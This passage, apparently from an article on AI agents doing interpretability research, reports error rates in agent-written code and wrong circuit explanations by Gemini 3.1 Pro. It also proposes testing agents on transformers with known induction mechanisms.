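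Requiring a test doesn't guarantee that it will run, either. With GPT-5.4, HYVE wrote the best plans for testing its hypotheses, but only 52 percent of its code ran without errors. Newer models probably write more reliable code. Wrong explanations are a harder problem. In a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3 8B, Gemini 3.1 Pro described seven of ten components wrongly, often treating signals that only correlated with the answer as causes of it. Khan and colleagues recommend accepting an explanation only after it passes causal validation and keeping failed experiments visible for human review.

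Researchers could also use transformers with known programs to test directly whether an agent can identify a route. They could train two models that do induction equally well, one through a label in the key and the other through a pointer in the query, and ask the agent which is which. The two models would give the same outputs and show the same attention patterns, and no published paper would contain the answer. To do better than guessing, the agent would have to intervene on the query or the key separately, or examine the weights.
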